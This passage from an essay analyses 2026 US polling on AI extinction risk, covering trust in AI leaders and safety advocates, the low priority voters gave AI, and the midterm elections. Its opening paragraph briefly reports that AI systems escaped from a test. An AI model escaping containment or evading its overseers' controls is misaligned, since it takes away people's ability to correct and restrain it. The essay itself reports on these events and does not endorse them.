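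The rise also doesn't show that the messaging worked. Over the same summer and autumn, AI systems escaped from a test, researchers resigned from Anthropic, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that by 20 September, 69% of Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Probably far fewer had seen any particular meme or video.

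Some of the events also involved messaging. Jacob Coxon's resignation, for example, came with a blunt warning, and pollsters do not appear to have asked whether the resignation or the warning worried people more.

A campaign could more easily measure its effect on public opinion by advertising in randomly chosen cities, then polling people in those cities and in others. To have a good chance of detecting a one-point change in a view that half the public holds, the poll would need about 40,000 people in each group, and more because people in the same city tend to resemble each other. The biggest national poll from the autumn questioned about 2,500 people. A campaign could therefore change the views of more than a million adults without ordinary polls detecting it.

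### Trust in the people who give the warnings

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's survey, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had little, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Yet in the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful.

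These answers are compatible because people can distrust someone's judgement or motives while accepting that they mean what they say. If only 24% of Americans trust AI leaders but about 50% think their warnings are sincere, then at least about 26% think the warnings are sincere without trusting the leaders. Source credibility therefore has more than one component, and a poll that measured only trust would underestimate how many people think a warning is sincere.

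A PJ Media columnist dismissed the same warnings, objecting to AI executives' interests rather than their tone. The columnist mocked them for saying their product might end humanity while asking the public to trust them, and accused Elon Musk of wanting regulation to hold back competitors.

People seem more willing to defer to scientists and regulators than to technology companies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to determine how advanced AI develops. Technology companies came fourth. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so it has an interest in this result. Wanting scientists to make decisions also isn't quite the same as believing them.

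In the ABC poll, 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. The two parties had been roughly level in April. Pew Research Center (2026) similarly found in July that 51% agreed with neither party's policies on AI. These figures support the ControlAI physicist's advice to stay out of party politics, since an advocate would gain little trust by siding with either party.

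No national poll appears to have asked how much people trust AI-safety advocates, whether academics, protesters or meme-makers. This is the most important gap in the polling, because the dismissal hypothesis is mainly about these advocates. Polls about trust in AI company leaders are a poor substitute, since people may suspect those leaders of promoting their products, a motive that volunteer protesters don't have.

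A poll on trust in AI-risk advocates would have to allow for people who have never heard of groups like MIRI or PauseAI. It could describe the advocates instead of naming them, and randomly assign each respondent a description such as "researchers who warn about AI", "activists" or "doomers". Comparing the answers would show how the labels affect trust. Repeating the poll every few months would show whether trust was rising or falling, though it couldn't show that memes had caused a fall.

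### Concern without priority

In a poll of 3,008 voters, Jain found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. The two groups barely overlapped: 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both thought it likely and gave AI priority.

Those 2% are about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely. Among all voters, 6% gave AI priority, so expecting AI to wipe out humanity made people hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading political issue. About two-thirds of the voters who gave AI priority didn't think extinction was likely, so they were presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs. These figures are approximate because of rounding.

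Some people who choose a frightening answer in a survey may not believe it. In the Politico poll, 17% of adults said they were nearly certain that AI would destroy humanity. If they all believed that, it would be odd for so few voters to put it near the top of their list. Others may believe it and feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *Terminator* when he talked about AI to The Associated Press, but said his biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He didn't think he could do anything to control AI.

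Jain and his colleagues expected opinion to move quickly once a theoretical danger became real. They compared AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. They conducted their poll in late May and early June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, so the following months were a partial test of that expectation.

AI became more important to voters. Earlier in the year it ranked 29th of 39 issues, according to Gizmodo, after rising more than any other issue over the previous twelve months. By the time of Coxon's resignation, it was 22nd of 39 in David Shor's ranking. Even in 29th place, AI was above guns, climate change and abortion, which all have powerful movements behind them, so a low rank doesn't rule out political influence, particularly if a small group of people cares intensely about the issue.

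The midterm elections on 3 November were a harder test because voters had to weigh all issues at once. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined. More people had heard September's extinction warnings than any earlier ones, but the warnings had not made AI the election's main issue.

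Data centres did matter to voters. Large majorities opposed building one in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In the ABC poll a few weeks earlier, 72% of respondents opposed a local data centre. Among Republicans, 58% did, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. But voters can oppose a data centre because of noise or higher electricity bills without thinking about superintelligence. Their opposition therefore gives advocates possible allies, but it isn't evidence that warnings about extinction have persuaded anyone.
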